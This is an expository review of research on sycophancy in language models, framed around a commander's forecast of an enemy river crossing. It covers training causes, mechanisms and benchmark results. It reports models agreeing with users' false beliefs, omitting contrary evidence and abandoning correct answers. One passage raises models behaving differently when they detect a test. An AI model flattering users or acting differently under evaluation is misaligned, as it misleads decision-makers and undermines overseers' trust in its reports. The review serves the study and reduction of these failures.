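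These results support a milder version of Heuer's account, in which contrary evidence usually moves people in the right direction but not far enough. They do not test the conditions that he and Jervis thought most favourable to a deceiver. Unlike a fact-check, which states plainly that a claim is false, a drone photograph of fuel trucks has to be interpreted, and it may arrive as one of hundreds of reports. People who accept an explicit correction could still explain away the photograph.

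It has also been difficult to separate bias from reasonable differences in trust, as in the example of the new agent. *The Fake News Effect* (2020) describes a way to do this. People first estimate a figure, such as a crime rate, choosing a number they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. A source that may or may not be truthful then tells them the true figure is higher or lower than their estimate. Since they considered both messages equally likely, an unbiased person learns nothing about whether the source is truthful. In practice, people trusted the source more when the message suited their politics.

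That is evidence of real bias, but it concerns what people want to believe, and a general may expect an attack in the north without wanting one there. Jervis thought that expectations generally matter more than desires when the two conflict, and an experiment about political preferences cannot show whether he was right.

People also differ in how biased they are. *Bayesian or biased* compared how people updated their political beliefs with an unbiased Bayesian benchmark. People who did better on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the benchmark. This is mildly encouraging for a headquarters that chooses its analysts well, although nobody in the experiment was trying to deceive the participants.

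### Which explanations could apply to a machine

A deceiver can exploit the starting estimate of any system that combines it with new evidence, even a simple program that applies Bayes' theorem. But an advisor's starting estimate may differ from the general's. Suppose the general starts at 80% north and the advisor, who knows less about the roads and the last war, starts at 50%. Both see the leak from the south and planted evidence with a ratio of 2. The general ends at 73% north and the advisor at 40%. To make the advisor also think north is more likely, the deceiver would need a ratio above 3, four times what he needs for the general.

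This protection disappears if the advisor starts with the same belief as the general. It might share that belief for good reasons, such as having the same maps and history, or because he told it what he expected.

The experiments with playing cards and suicide notes tested people, so they show little about how a language model handles evidence. A model trained on human writing may have picked up the human habit of explaining evidence away, but only tests on models can show whether it has. The problem of small increments depends more on how people set up the system. A model that reads ten days of reports together could weigh them as a whole. If it only updates the previous day's summary each morning, it could miss the same kind of information that the analysts missed in 1973, because the summary may leave out every report that seemed too weak to matter.

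Career interests and loyalty to a published estimate can discourage people and institutions from reversing themselves, but not a model. Staff who have issued an estimate with a model's help may still be reluctant to ask it the question again from the beginning.

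## What sycophancy is and how training produces it

A language model has no career to protect, but its training can still make it agree with the general for reasons unrelated to the enemy. Researchers disagree about which part of training causes this, partly because they use the word "sycophancy" for several behaviours that don't always occur together.

### Forms of sycophancy

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, meaning endorsing what a user says when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

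This definition is easy to apply to the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, because anyone can look up the answer, but it is harder to apply to a forecast. On the fourth evening in the river case, nobody outside the enemy's headquarters knows where the attack will come, so a critic can only compare the advisor's answer with the reports. Shapira and colleagues use a simpler standard in their mathematics. They count agreement with false beliefs and exclude mistakes the model would make without hearing the user's view.

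The advisor could be sycophantic in several ways. It could openly agree that the attack will come in the north. It could omit the fuel trucks, which are the main objection. It could match the general's certainty, giving the north a 90% chance because he sounded sure, even though the reports support only 60%. It could rank the south first, then back down when the general objected, even though no new report had come in. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list all of these, along with hedged wording that signals agreement but leaves room to deny it. The advisor in the river case came close to such hedging when it mentioned the trucks near the end and called them probable resupply.

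Omission is the hardest form of sycophancy for the general to notice, because he would have to know what else was in the reports. It is also hard to count, so most studies of training measure open agreement or backing down, because researchers can check whether an answer changed.

Even these measurements are open to dispute. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, reviewed the common tests and found no settled definition of sycophancy. Giving the model a user's biography may test for ordinary personalisation instead, and asking it "Are you sure?" may only show that it is easily thrown off by anything. None of the studies they reviewed asked people whether the answers seemed sycophantic.

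### Four reasons an advisor might agree

An advisor may agree with its principal because it has seen the same evidence, including the decoy reports. To check, one could delete the general's sentence and then, separately, the decoy reports. If only the second deletion changes the answer to the south, the reports caused the agreement.

The advisor may also share the general's prior belief. We can test this by giving it the maps and the history, but not current reports or anyone's opinion, and asking it about the river.

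The advisor may instead treat the general's view as evidence, since he may know things that are not in the reports. Suppose he has been right in 70% of similar calls, for reasons independent of the reports. His saying "north" then has a likelihood ratio of 70/30, or about 2.3, and an advisor that started at 50% should move to 70%. One could test for this by changing what the general could know. If the advisor learns that he has only read the same reports, his opinion should change its estimate very little, unless he interprets the reports better than the advisor does.

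Finally, the advisor may copy the general's view without justification. Suppose it learns that he chose "north" by tossing a coin. His choice carries no information, so any shift towards his view is a mistake. Only this fourth kind of agreement is sycophancy, though it can be mixed with the others. For example, an advisor that moves from 50% to 90% on testimony that justifies only 70% has treated a likelihood ratio of 2.3 as if it were 9.

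Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, ran similar tests on multiple-choice questions. Before each question, they put a sentence that named one of the options, and they varied who was speaking. The models gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time", so they treated opinions partly as testimony. But mentioning an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. And someone who is almost always wrong does worse than chance on a question with four options, so his choice should count slightly against an option, but no suggestion moved any model away from the option named.

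### How preference tuning amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues describe how a mild preference among raters can produce a large change in a model. They cite earlier work by Mrinank Sharma and others, which found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters may prefer agreement because they find it supportive or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are an important cause, the problem should be worst when people rate answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues offer this only as a conjecture, but it would apply to a headquarters that tuned a model on its own officers' ratings.

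In the standard Bradley-Terry method, the difference between a reward model's scores for two answers is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the higher-scoring one. If raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time, the odds are about 1.6 to 1, and that answer scores about 0.5 higher.

Optimization then shifts the model towards high-scoring answers. In the ideal case, each answer's new probability is proportional to

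old probability × e^(β × reward)

where e is about 2.72 and β sets how strongly training favours reward. Shapira and colleagues multiply the reward by β and divide the penalty for moving away from the starting model by β. Many other papers use β for the penalty itself, in which case a larger β means less change.

For a given prompt, agreement becomes more common exactly when

average of e^(β × reward) over agreeing answers > average of e^(β × reward) over correcting answers

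Both averages are taken over the answers the starting model would give. If β is small enough, one can simply compare the average rewards.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 40% of the time, every agreeing answer gets 0.5 more reward than every correcting answer, and β is 2. The odds of agreement start at 40 to 60, or 0.67. Training multiplies them by e^(2 × 0.5), or about 2.72, which raises them to 1.81, so the model now agrees 64% of the time.

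| β | Agreement if agreeing answers earn 0.5 more | Agreement if they earn 0.5 less |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no tuning) | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 52% | 29% |
| 2 | 64% | 20% |
| 4 | 83% | 8% |

This multiplies the old odds, as Bayes' theorem does, but here the multiplier comes from the raters' preferences and carries no information about the enemy. The same training makes the model less sycophantic if raters prefer answers that correct mistakes. It has little effect on a model that rarely agreed before training. With β at 2 and the same 0.5 advantage, a model that agreed 1% of the time would agree only about 3% of the time afterward.

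Comparing average rewards can mislead when β is large. Suppose 95% of agreeing answers earn a reward of 0 and 5% earn 3 because they are exceptionally well written, while every correcting answer earns 0.5. Correcting answers earn more on average, 0.5 against 0.15. With β at 0.5, agreement falls from 40% to 38%. With β at 2, it rises to 84%, because strong optimization makes the rare answers with very high rewards much more common.

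Shapira and colleagues then looked for such reward gaps in practice. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored the responses with publicly available reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They also had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher on average and fell on the others.

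This supports the theory's prediction about direction. It also means that correcting the user earned a higher reward on most of these questions. However, the questions had known answers, and a reward model may identify a good correction about a historical date more reliably than a good objection to a general's forecast.

### What the preference data contain

The theory depends on raters favouring agreement, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak tendency to do so. They examined three datasets of human choices between model answers. In one, made by the AI company Anthropic, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which surveyed people in five countries. Ties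 were the most common result in all three.

Much of this preference was harmless, because raters often favoured agreement with claims that were true. For contested factual claims, the closest match to a forecast about the enemy, the margins were 9.8, 7.8 and 1.1 points. Raters also preferred agreement more strongly when the user seemed unwilling to hear criticism. Even when raters were right to favour agreement, a reward model trained on many such choices may learn to reward agreement in general.

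Developers sometimes use another model in place of human raters, which can introduce the same problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model with 20 pairs of instructions, where one in each pair promoted a value and the other promoted its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the instructions that promoted the values and 36.9% with their opposites. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to produce it. Randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

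In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied a version of OLMo 3, an open model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. Its preference tuning uses direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. When a user challenged its correct answers, the model abandoned 12% of them before this stage and 32% after it.

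The preference data contained almost nothing that looked sycophantic. The preferred answers agreed with the user about as often as the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred answer just 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible for sycophancy did not reduce it.

Blank and colleagues traced the sycophancy to the models that had written the answers. In about half of the data, a large model wrote every preferred answer and a very small one wrote every rejected answer. The large model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the small one. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels, making the small model's answers the preferred ones, the rate was 0.6%.

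Raters' preference for agreement therefore doesn't explain this case. The rest of Shapira and colleagues' account could still apply, because their theorem covers any behaviour that tends to accompany high reward. If training in effect rewards answers for resembling the large model's, the student may also pick up that model's tendency to give in. A developer could find no flattery in the data and still produce a sycophantic advisor.

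### Which stage of training is responsible

Yang, Zehr and colleagues argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) that sycophancy is mostly in place before preference tuning begins. They tested three open model families after each stage of training, including supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to follow instructions by imitating example answers. Across three tests, models that had reached only this stage had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference tuning. Preference tuning raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

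Three of those four increases were in OLMo 3:

| Test (OLMo 3, scores in %) | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user argues | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Validates the user when giving personal advice | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

On the opinion test, where 50% would be neutral, the largest increase came in the final stage. This stage rewards answers a program can check, so it should have little to do with pleasing anyone. Evidently, rewarding correctness on some tasks doesn't prevent a model from becoming more agreeable on others.

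The first row seems to conflict with Blank and colleagues, who found that retreat more than doubled during preference tuning in the same model. The two groups applied different kinds of pressure, which may explain the discrepancy. Blank and colleagues used short challenges, such as "I think you are wrong", on questions that every model they studied could answer. Yang and colleagues used increasingly forceful rebuttals, ending with ones that cited sources. A model that already gives in to 60% of strong arguments has less room to get worse, but preference tuning could still make it give in to weak ones.

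Yang and colleagues also acknowledge a problem that makes it harder to rule out preference tuning as a cause of sycophancy. Other models wrote many of the example answers used in fine-tuning, and those models had been through preference tuning themselves. The sycophancy could have started in that earlier tuning and spread through the examples.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), the largest of these studies, tested 741 versions of models from 30 lines of training. Huang and Cai gave each version a short moral story and wrote its first verdict for it, so that every version started from the same answer. They then compared how often it dropped that verdict after an opposing opinion and after a neutral remark. In most lines, the models already yielded to the opposing opinion before fine-tuning or preference tuning began, and later training sometimes increased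 this tendency and sometimes reduced it.

The timing of the effect depended on the training data. At the end of OLMo 3's first phase of training, an opposing opinion made the model abandon its answer 24 percentage points more often. The developers then introduced text containing instructions and answers, and within 2,000 training steps the figure was 59 points. In another model, Apertus, the effect stayed low until fine-tuning, then rose from 10 to 27 points.

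Huang and Cai also looked at which stories made each model give way, and found that this depended largely on later training. Among models with the same base, the version that had just finished preference tuning predicted the final model's weak points very well, while a related model that had been trained differently predicted them poorly. A deceiver who practised on a public model related to the general's advisor might learn that such models tend to give way, but not which questions would make the advisor give way.

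### The dispute over base models

The disagreement about base models, which have learned only to predict text, goes back several years. In 2022, as Yao and colleagues recount, Ethan Perez and others reported that large base models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that preference tuning neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, Jerry Wei and others found similar behaviour in Google's large base models, but a blogger known as nostalgebraist repeated one of the 2022 tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

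Newer research has not settled how much sycophancy comes from initial training and how much from later training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that base models generally give way much less than tuned ones to casual hints and similar cues, and concludes that later training is largely responsible. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) reports patterns of internal activity associated with character traits, including sycophancy, after 0.22% of OLMo 3's initial training. Strengthening or weakening these early patterns still changed the behaviour of the finished model.

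These findings are compatible. Human writing includes flatterers and yes-men, and a model trained on it may need to represent them internally to predict what they write next. This doesn't mean that the model will flatter its own users, but later training could draw on the existing pattern.

Yao and colleagues suggest reconciling the results differently, by separating deference from retreat. A model defers when it goes along with a claim that appears in the prompt with the question, and retreats when it drops an answer it has already given. All of their base models deferred, and ranked sources in much the same order as the tuned models that came from them. After a plain "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers, while every tuned model dropped its answers more often than its base did. If the user named an alternative in this second turn, the tuned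 models adopted it on 61–100% of questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12–52% when the same suggestion came before the question.

Whether a model changes its answer depends on how hard a claim pushes it and how firmly it held the answer. Suppose the advisor favours the south by 2 to 1, and the general's opinion multiplies the odds on the north by e (about 2.7). The odds on the south fall to 0.74 to 1, and the advisor switches to the north. If it had favoured the south by 50 to 1, the same push would have left the odds at 18 to 1. Tuned models hold their answers much more firmly than base models do, so they can change fewer answers even while giving the user's opinion as much weight or more. This is a problem for forecasts, because the evidence about an enemy's plans seldom justifies odds of 50 to 1.

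Huang and Cai's results complicate this division, since many of their base models also retreated. They tested whether models would stick to moral verdicts written by the researchers, whereas Yao and colleagues tested whether models would stick to their own answers to factual questions. The base models may also differ. Developers now often include instructions and answers in the later part of a base model's training, as OLMo 3's developers did, so a modern base model may already have learned some of an assistant's habits.

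In the river case, the general states his expectation before the advisor answers, so deference matters more than retreat. If Yao and colleagues are right, deference comes from learning to predict human text, and better preference data alone would not remove it.

### What happens inside the model

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that carry the user's opinion. They focused on attention heads, small components that move information from one part of the text to another. They chose science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user named a wrong answer.

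They ran the model on each question with and without the opinion, then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the run without the opinion into the run with it. If this moved the model back towards the correct answer, that head was helping to produce the mistake. As a control, they swapped the letters on two of the options, which changed the correct letter without introducing an opinion. Heads that mattered in both experiments were probably just retrieving the answer, while those that mattered only in the first were carrying information about the opinion.

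The opinion heads came earlier. In a version of Meta's Llama with 32 processing layers, the opinion began to affect the result at around layer 12, while the answer emerged only from layer 17 onwards. The opinion is therefore already present when the model retrieves its answer, and it seems to steer the model to the wrong one rather than replace a right answer the model had already settled on.

Chen and colleagues then disabled the opinion heads. In the Llama model, disabling a few of them removed most of the sycophantic agreement and only slightly reduced accuracy on questions without an opinion. In the other two models, from Mistral and Google, the opinion was spread across more heads.

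The model relied on mostly the same heads when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, for instance by calling hydrogen the lightest and most abundant element, so these heads were doing more than copying a word from the prompt. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", the model relied on a largely different set of heads, some of which seemed to suppress its original answer. This fits Yao and colleagues' view that deference and retreat are separate behaviours, and it suggests that fixing one might not fix the other.

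All three models were small by current standards, and they answered factual questions without reasoning at length first. An advisor that works through a hundred intelligence reports might handle the general's opinion differently. The experiment also used only wrong opinions, so it can't show whether these heads also carry useful testimony. If they do, disabling them would make the advisor ignore a general who had good reason to expect the attack in the north.

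## How far current models follow a user's belief against the evidence

Published rates of sycophancy range from about 15% to 95%, largely because researchers have measured different things. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite two studies. One found sycophancy in 58.2% of cases, but most of these were models replacing wrong answers with right ones. In the other, models agreed with wrong opinions 63.7% of the time, but the models were small and some knew few of the answers. Neither study gave a model documents that contradicted the user.

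### An opinion stated before the question

In the river case, the general states his expectation and then asks for an assessment. The closest common test follows the same order with exam questions. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects. Before each question they put a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", always naming one of the three wrong options. The models chose that option 63.7% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

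Some of this agreement would have happened without the user's opinion. A model guessing at random would pick the named option 25% of the time, and one that got 60% of the questions right and spread its mistakes evenly would pick it about 13% of the time. The opinion therefore probably accounts for 40 to 50 of the 63.7 percentage points, which is still a large effect.

It is less clear how well these results apply to modern advisors. All seven models were small, each with roughly seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Two, OPT and Pythia, are base models that score close to chance on MMLU, so they had little knowledge for a user's opinion to override. The models also had to reply with a single letter, so they could not reason in writing or tell the user why he was wrong.

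Wang and colleagues also varied how the user described his expertise. Agreement changed by no more than 4.4 points for any model, whether he claimed to be a beginner or an authority. Yao and colleagues found that models gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was nearly always wrong. Two differences between the studies may explain why these results seem to conflict. Yao and colleagues measured shifts in the probability of each option, which can be too small to change the answer. Their stranger was also a much worse source than an honest beginner.

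Sycophancy depended more on grammatical person than on expertise. It was 13.6% higher on average when the user stated a belief in the first person ("I believe") than when the prompt reported the same belief in the third person. A staff officer who passed on the general's view might therefore get a somewhat more independent answer than the general would.

### Pushing back on an answer

In the other common design, the user objects after the model has answered. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions about mathematics and medicine, then argued against their answers. They counted a change of answer as sycophantic whether the new answer was right or wrong. The 58.2% of cases they counted as sycophantic therefore include 43.5% in which the model went from a wrong answer to a right one, and only 14.7% in which it went from right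 to wrong.

A general would welcome most of those changes, since an advisor that never accepted a correction would be useless. The total doesn't show whether the models learned or gave in to pressure that happened to point the right way. When Yang and colleagues reused the test, they counted only the changes from right to wrong.

The 14.7% is a share of all cases, including those in which the first answer was already wrong. If 60% of the first answers were right (an invented figure), the models would have abandoned about 24% of their correct answers. Yao and colleagues report that in earlier studies a simple objection led chat models to drop between 10% and 80% of their correct answers, depending on the model and the wording.

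Two studies differ on whether models follow the user more when the user objects before the model answers or afterwards. *PARROT* (2025), a paper that introduces another sycophancy test, reports that Fanous and colleagues found more drift towards the user when the rebuttal came before the model's answer. Yao and colleagues found that tuned models adopted a wrong answer much more often when the user named it after the models had answered. The studies used different models, questions and arguments, so it is hard to say whether the general would do more damage by stating his view first or by objecting later.

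### Both sides of one dispute

These tests need questions with known answers. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this requirement by showing models both sides of a quarrel. It used 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum readers had cleared the poster in every case. GPT-4o then rewrote each story from the other person's point of view. A consistent judge should clear one side and blame the other, but the 11 models cleared both in 48% of cases on average. The rate was 15% for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 68% for a small Llama model.

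A model could clear both sides of a quarrel because it is lenient, not because it sides with the user. A judge who cleared 70% of people at random would clear both sides 49% of the time. Cheng and colleagues also retold the stories in the third person, so that the user was no longer a party to the quarrel. The rate fell only from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o, and it rose from 67% to 68% for a large Llama model. These models seem mostly to have accepted whichever account they read, whether or not it was the user's.

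The advisor could still harm the general by accepting a slanted summary from his staff, even when nobody states an opinion. The general could also put his belief into the question by asking which roads the enemy will use after crossing in the north. Cheng and colleagues tested something similar with 3,777 statements that rested on doubtful assumptions, and the models left the assumption unchallenged 86% of the time. On everyday requests for advice, models accepted the user's framing in 88% of answers, compared with 60% for human advisers.

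### Comparing the shift with Bayes' theorem

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the general's problem because one of its tasks is forecasting. A model reads part of a negotiation or a persuasive conversation and estimates the probability of a particular outcome. The other two tasks ask for judgements about what is moral and what a culture finds acceptable. In all three tasks, the model receives the same evidence three times, once with no opinion, once with a named third party's opinion, and once with the user's.

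The third-party version is a useful control, because anyone's opinion may be evidence and only the extra movement for the user suggests deference to him in particular. (It is an imperfect control, because a user who quotes only one side may be hinting at his own view.)

Atwell and colleagues report the average shift in log odds. The table shows what each shift would do to a 50% estimate, assuming natural logarithms.

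| Model | After a third party's opinion | After the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 65% |
| Phi-4 14B | 55% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |

The two smallest models ignored third parties and followed the user. GPT-4o mini moved nearly as far for a stranger as for the user, so it was mostly deferring to opinions in general. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) supports this view of sycophancy. In its experiments, models also revised their answers in response to outside sources, more so when the information seemed well supported, and deferred to users even when no approval was at stake. The paper argues that sycophancy occurs when this updating, which is generally useful, gives a user's claim too much weight.

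The shifts for the last three models in the table are small. A move from 50% to 54% would rarely change where a general puts his reserve. But these are averages, so a model could still have adopted the user's belief completely on a few questions.

Atwell and colleagues also checked whether each model's conclusions followed from its own probabilities. They asked the model for its prior and for the probability of the evidence under each outcome, then compared its actual conclusion with the one Bayes' theorem gives. Suppose an advisor starts at 50% north and its own figures give the fuel trucks a likelihood ratio of 0.2. It should then put the north at 17%. If it says 40% before the general has said anything, it is already off by 23 points.

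Errors of about that size were normal. Claude Haiku 4.5's typical error (the root mean square) was 27 points whether or not the prompt included the user's opinion. GPT-4o mini's fell from 20 to 18 when the opinion was included. Sycophancy increased the error when a model had moved too far towards the outcome the user favoured, and usually reduced it when the model had not moved far enough. Atwell and colleagues rightly don't treat that reduction as an improvement in reasoning. For these two models, poor handling of evidence was a larger problem than the user's influence.

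In the forecasting task, the researchers had a model write scenarios that made an outcome more likely, and the user then predicted that outcome. The task therefore shows how much a user's opinion adds to evidence that already supports it, not how far a model follows the user against the evidence. The general's case is different because the photograph contradicts his opinion.

### When the prompt contains contrary evidence

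*Why LLMs Give In* (2026) describes 1.2 million trials on medical questions. In some of them, the user's question contained a false claim, while the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) contained the verified answer. A model counted as resisting the false claim if it answered correctly.

This test is easier than the river case. The system prompt states the answer, so a model can pass by repeating it, whereas the fuel trucks in the river case only make a southern attack more likely. The scoring is also lenient, because it would pass a reply that gave the right answer but played it down, as the general's advisor played down the trucks.

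*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which six models judged whether items were truthful or deceptive, sometimes under pressure towards a false verdict. Between the first and third of four test conditions, the accuracy of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, fell from 73% to 55% on deceptive items and rose from 74% to 78% on truthful ones. The other five models showed the same pattern. When the models could review and refine their own answers, they recovered only partly, with o3 reaching 62% on deceptive items.

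Pressure seems to have made o3 both readier to call items truthful and worse at telling truthful items from deceptive ones. By a standard signal-detection calculation, its accuracy on deceptive items should have fallen to about 69% if its ability to tell them apart had stayed the same, but it fell to 55%. This matters for the river case because an advisor may have to judge whether the bridging equipment is a decoy while the general is telling it that the equipment is real.

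A model may also never see the contrary evidence. Many advisors search a collection of documents and read only what the search returns. *FVA-RAG* (Ravishankara, 2025) uses the term "retrieval sycophancy" for searches that favour documents supporting the user's premise, even when it is false. On 817 questions designed to invite common misconceptions, GPT-4o answered about 80% correctly when the system also searched for counter-evidence, compared with 71–74% under two other search methods. An advisor that searched for "northern crossing" because the general had used those words might find documents about the bridging equipment and never open the report on the trucks.

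None of these studies tests a model's forecast from conflicting intelligence reports after a commander has said what he expects. Researchers could run such a test without knowing where the attack eventually came, by swapping "south" for "north" in the commander's sentence and comparing the model's two estimates. Suppose the model gave a northern attack a 60% chance when he expected the north and a 30% chance when he expected the south. The odds would be 1.5 and 0.43, a 3.5-fold difference. If the two opinions shift the odds by the same factor in opposite directions, that factor is about 1.9.

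They could then remove the photograph of the trucks to measure its effect. Suppose the photograph cut the odds on the north to a fifth of what they were without it when nobody had given an opinion, but only to two-thirds after the general had spoken. His opinion would then have reduced the effect of the evidence as well as shifting the estimate. The strong form of the echo claim needs a result like this, because an advisor that is biased by a fixed amount will still reverse its estimate if enough contrary reports arrive.

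### Size, reasoning and newer models

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) provides the widest comparison of model types, testing 17 models in five-turn conversations. In some, the researchers assigned the model a side in a debate and had the user repeatedly disagree without giving reasons. In others, the user asked questions that rested on a stereotype or a false premise and then defended it. The researchers concluded that tuning a base model into an assistant increases sycophancy, while larger size and reasoning training strengthen resistance to it.

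The results for tuning are more mixed than that.

| Base model → tuned model | Kept its side after one objection | Turns it resisted a false premise |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71% → 15% | 1.65 → 1.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100% → 98% | 2.12 → 2.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 89% → 100% | 2.15 → 2.35 |
| Llama 3 8B | 94% → 45% | 1.59 → 1.45 |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% → 99% | 2.40 → 1.90 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92% → 86% | 1.51 → 1.86 |

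In the debates, tuning made only two models much worse, both of them small. It made five of the six models worse on questions that rested on stereotypes, but it made four of the six better at resisting false premises, which are the closest match to a general's mistaken belief. The base models needed example conversations in the prompt before they could hold a dialogue, which may have affected their behavior.

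In the debates, the tuned Qwen model with 72 billion parameters held its side for 4.90 turns on average, compared with 0.83 for the one with 7 billion. But the researchers had told the models to defend that side, so the larger model may simply have been better at following instructions. On false premises the two were much closer, at 2.35 turns for the larger model and 1.93 for the smaller. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, also did slightly better on false premises. DeepSeek's reasoning model resisted for 3.21 turns and its ordinary one for 2.88, while OpenAI's reasoning model, o3-mini, resisted for 2.98 and GPT-4o for 2.92.

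Cheng and colleagues found no consistent effect of model size on sycophancy in their tests of advice and personal conflict. They note that in earlier research a small Llama model was twice as sycophantic about facts as a large one, although the two score similarly on social questions. The gap on facts is likely because larger models know more facts and so hold their answers more firmly. That knowledge would help an advisor much less with a forecast.

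Newer models don't improve on every measure. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said it had made changes to reduce sycophancy. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 told both sides of a quarrel they weren't at fault 22% of the time, down from 40% for GPT-4o. But it accepted doubtful assumptions about 95% of the time, up from 84%. A developer could truthfully report progress on one measure while its model got worse on another.

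*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compares how 2026 models reply to people who describe conflicts at work and in their personal lives. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was consistently the least sycophantic, while Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus had moderate to high sycophancy scores. Work conflicts tended to produce less sycophancy than personal ones, which is mildly encouraging for use in a military headquarters. However, other language models scored the replies, and the scenarios did not involve weighing reports. None of these tests includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the leading models at the end of 2026, so they cannot show whether rates of sycophancy have fallen in the models that an armed force might buy today.

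### From the test to the headquarters

A model that scores low on a sycophancy test may still be sycophantic in ordinary use. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, cites a finding by Kim and Khashabi that models are significantly more sycophantic when a user's input reads as conversational feedback than when it reads as an evaluation task. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that sycophancy also varies with how people access a model. A military AI advisor would have its own system prompt, search tools and interface, which a test of the bare model doesn't cover.

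Developers also change their models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after widespread criticism that it echoed users uncritically. Cheng and colleagues had tested a release from November 2024. Anyone who relied on a GPT-4o score that spring could have been using a noticeably more agreeable model than the one tested.

A harder problem is that a model might detect a test and behave differently. An exam question with a wrong opinion attached looks like a test, while a general's request among a hundred reports doesn't. If models are more careful when they detect a test, published rates of agreement with users' wrong beliefs are too low. Kim and Khashabi's result is consistent with this, but it doesn't show that the models detected a test, since a conversation also differs from an evaluation in tone and in what the user seems to want. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies,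 Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue that claims about models' awareness of evaluation need explicit conditions and scoring procedures. A useful experiment would embed the same conflict between an opinion and the reports in realistic staff work, with and without a clear sign that it was a test.

The users in these tests are artificial too. Batzner and colleagues found no study that asked people how they perceived the answers, and they suggest a plainer name such as "agreeableness bias" for what the tests detect. For the general, how the test users behave matters more than the name. Hong and colleagues' debater repeats one sentence four times without ever giving a reason, and Wang and colleagues' user is always wrong.

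Real commanders are sometimes right, so a test that uses only their mistakes can be misleading. Suppose a user is right 70% of the time and a model is right 60% of the time on its own. If the model can't tell when the user is wrong, it would be right more often by always agreeing with him, but a test that used only his mistakes would give it the worst possible score. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* therefore measures whether models accept correct suggestions as well as whether they resist wrong ones. *Pander Score* (2026) instead checks whether the user's message contains new evidence or only a belief. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training a model to resist users can also make it worse at learning from them, so a low sycophancy rate could just mean that a model rarely changes its answer, even when the user is right.

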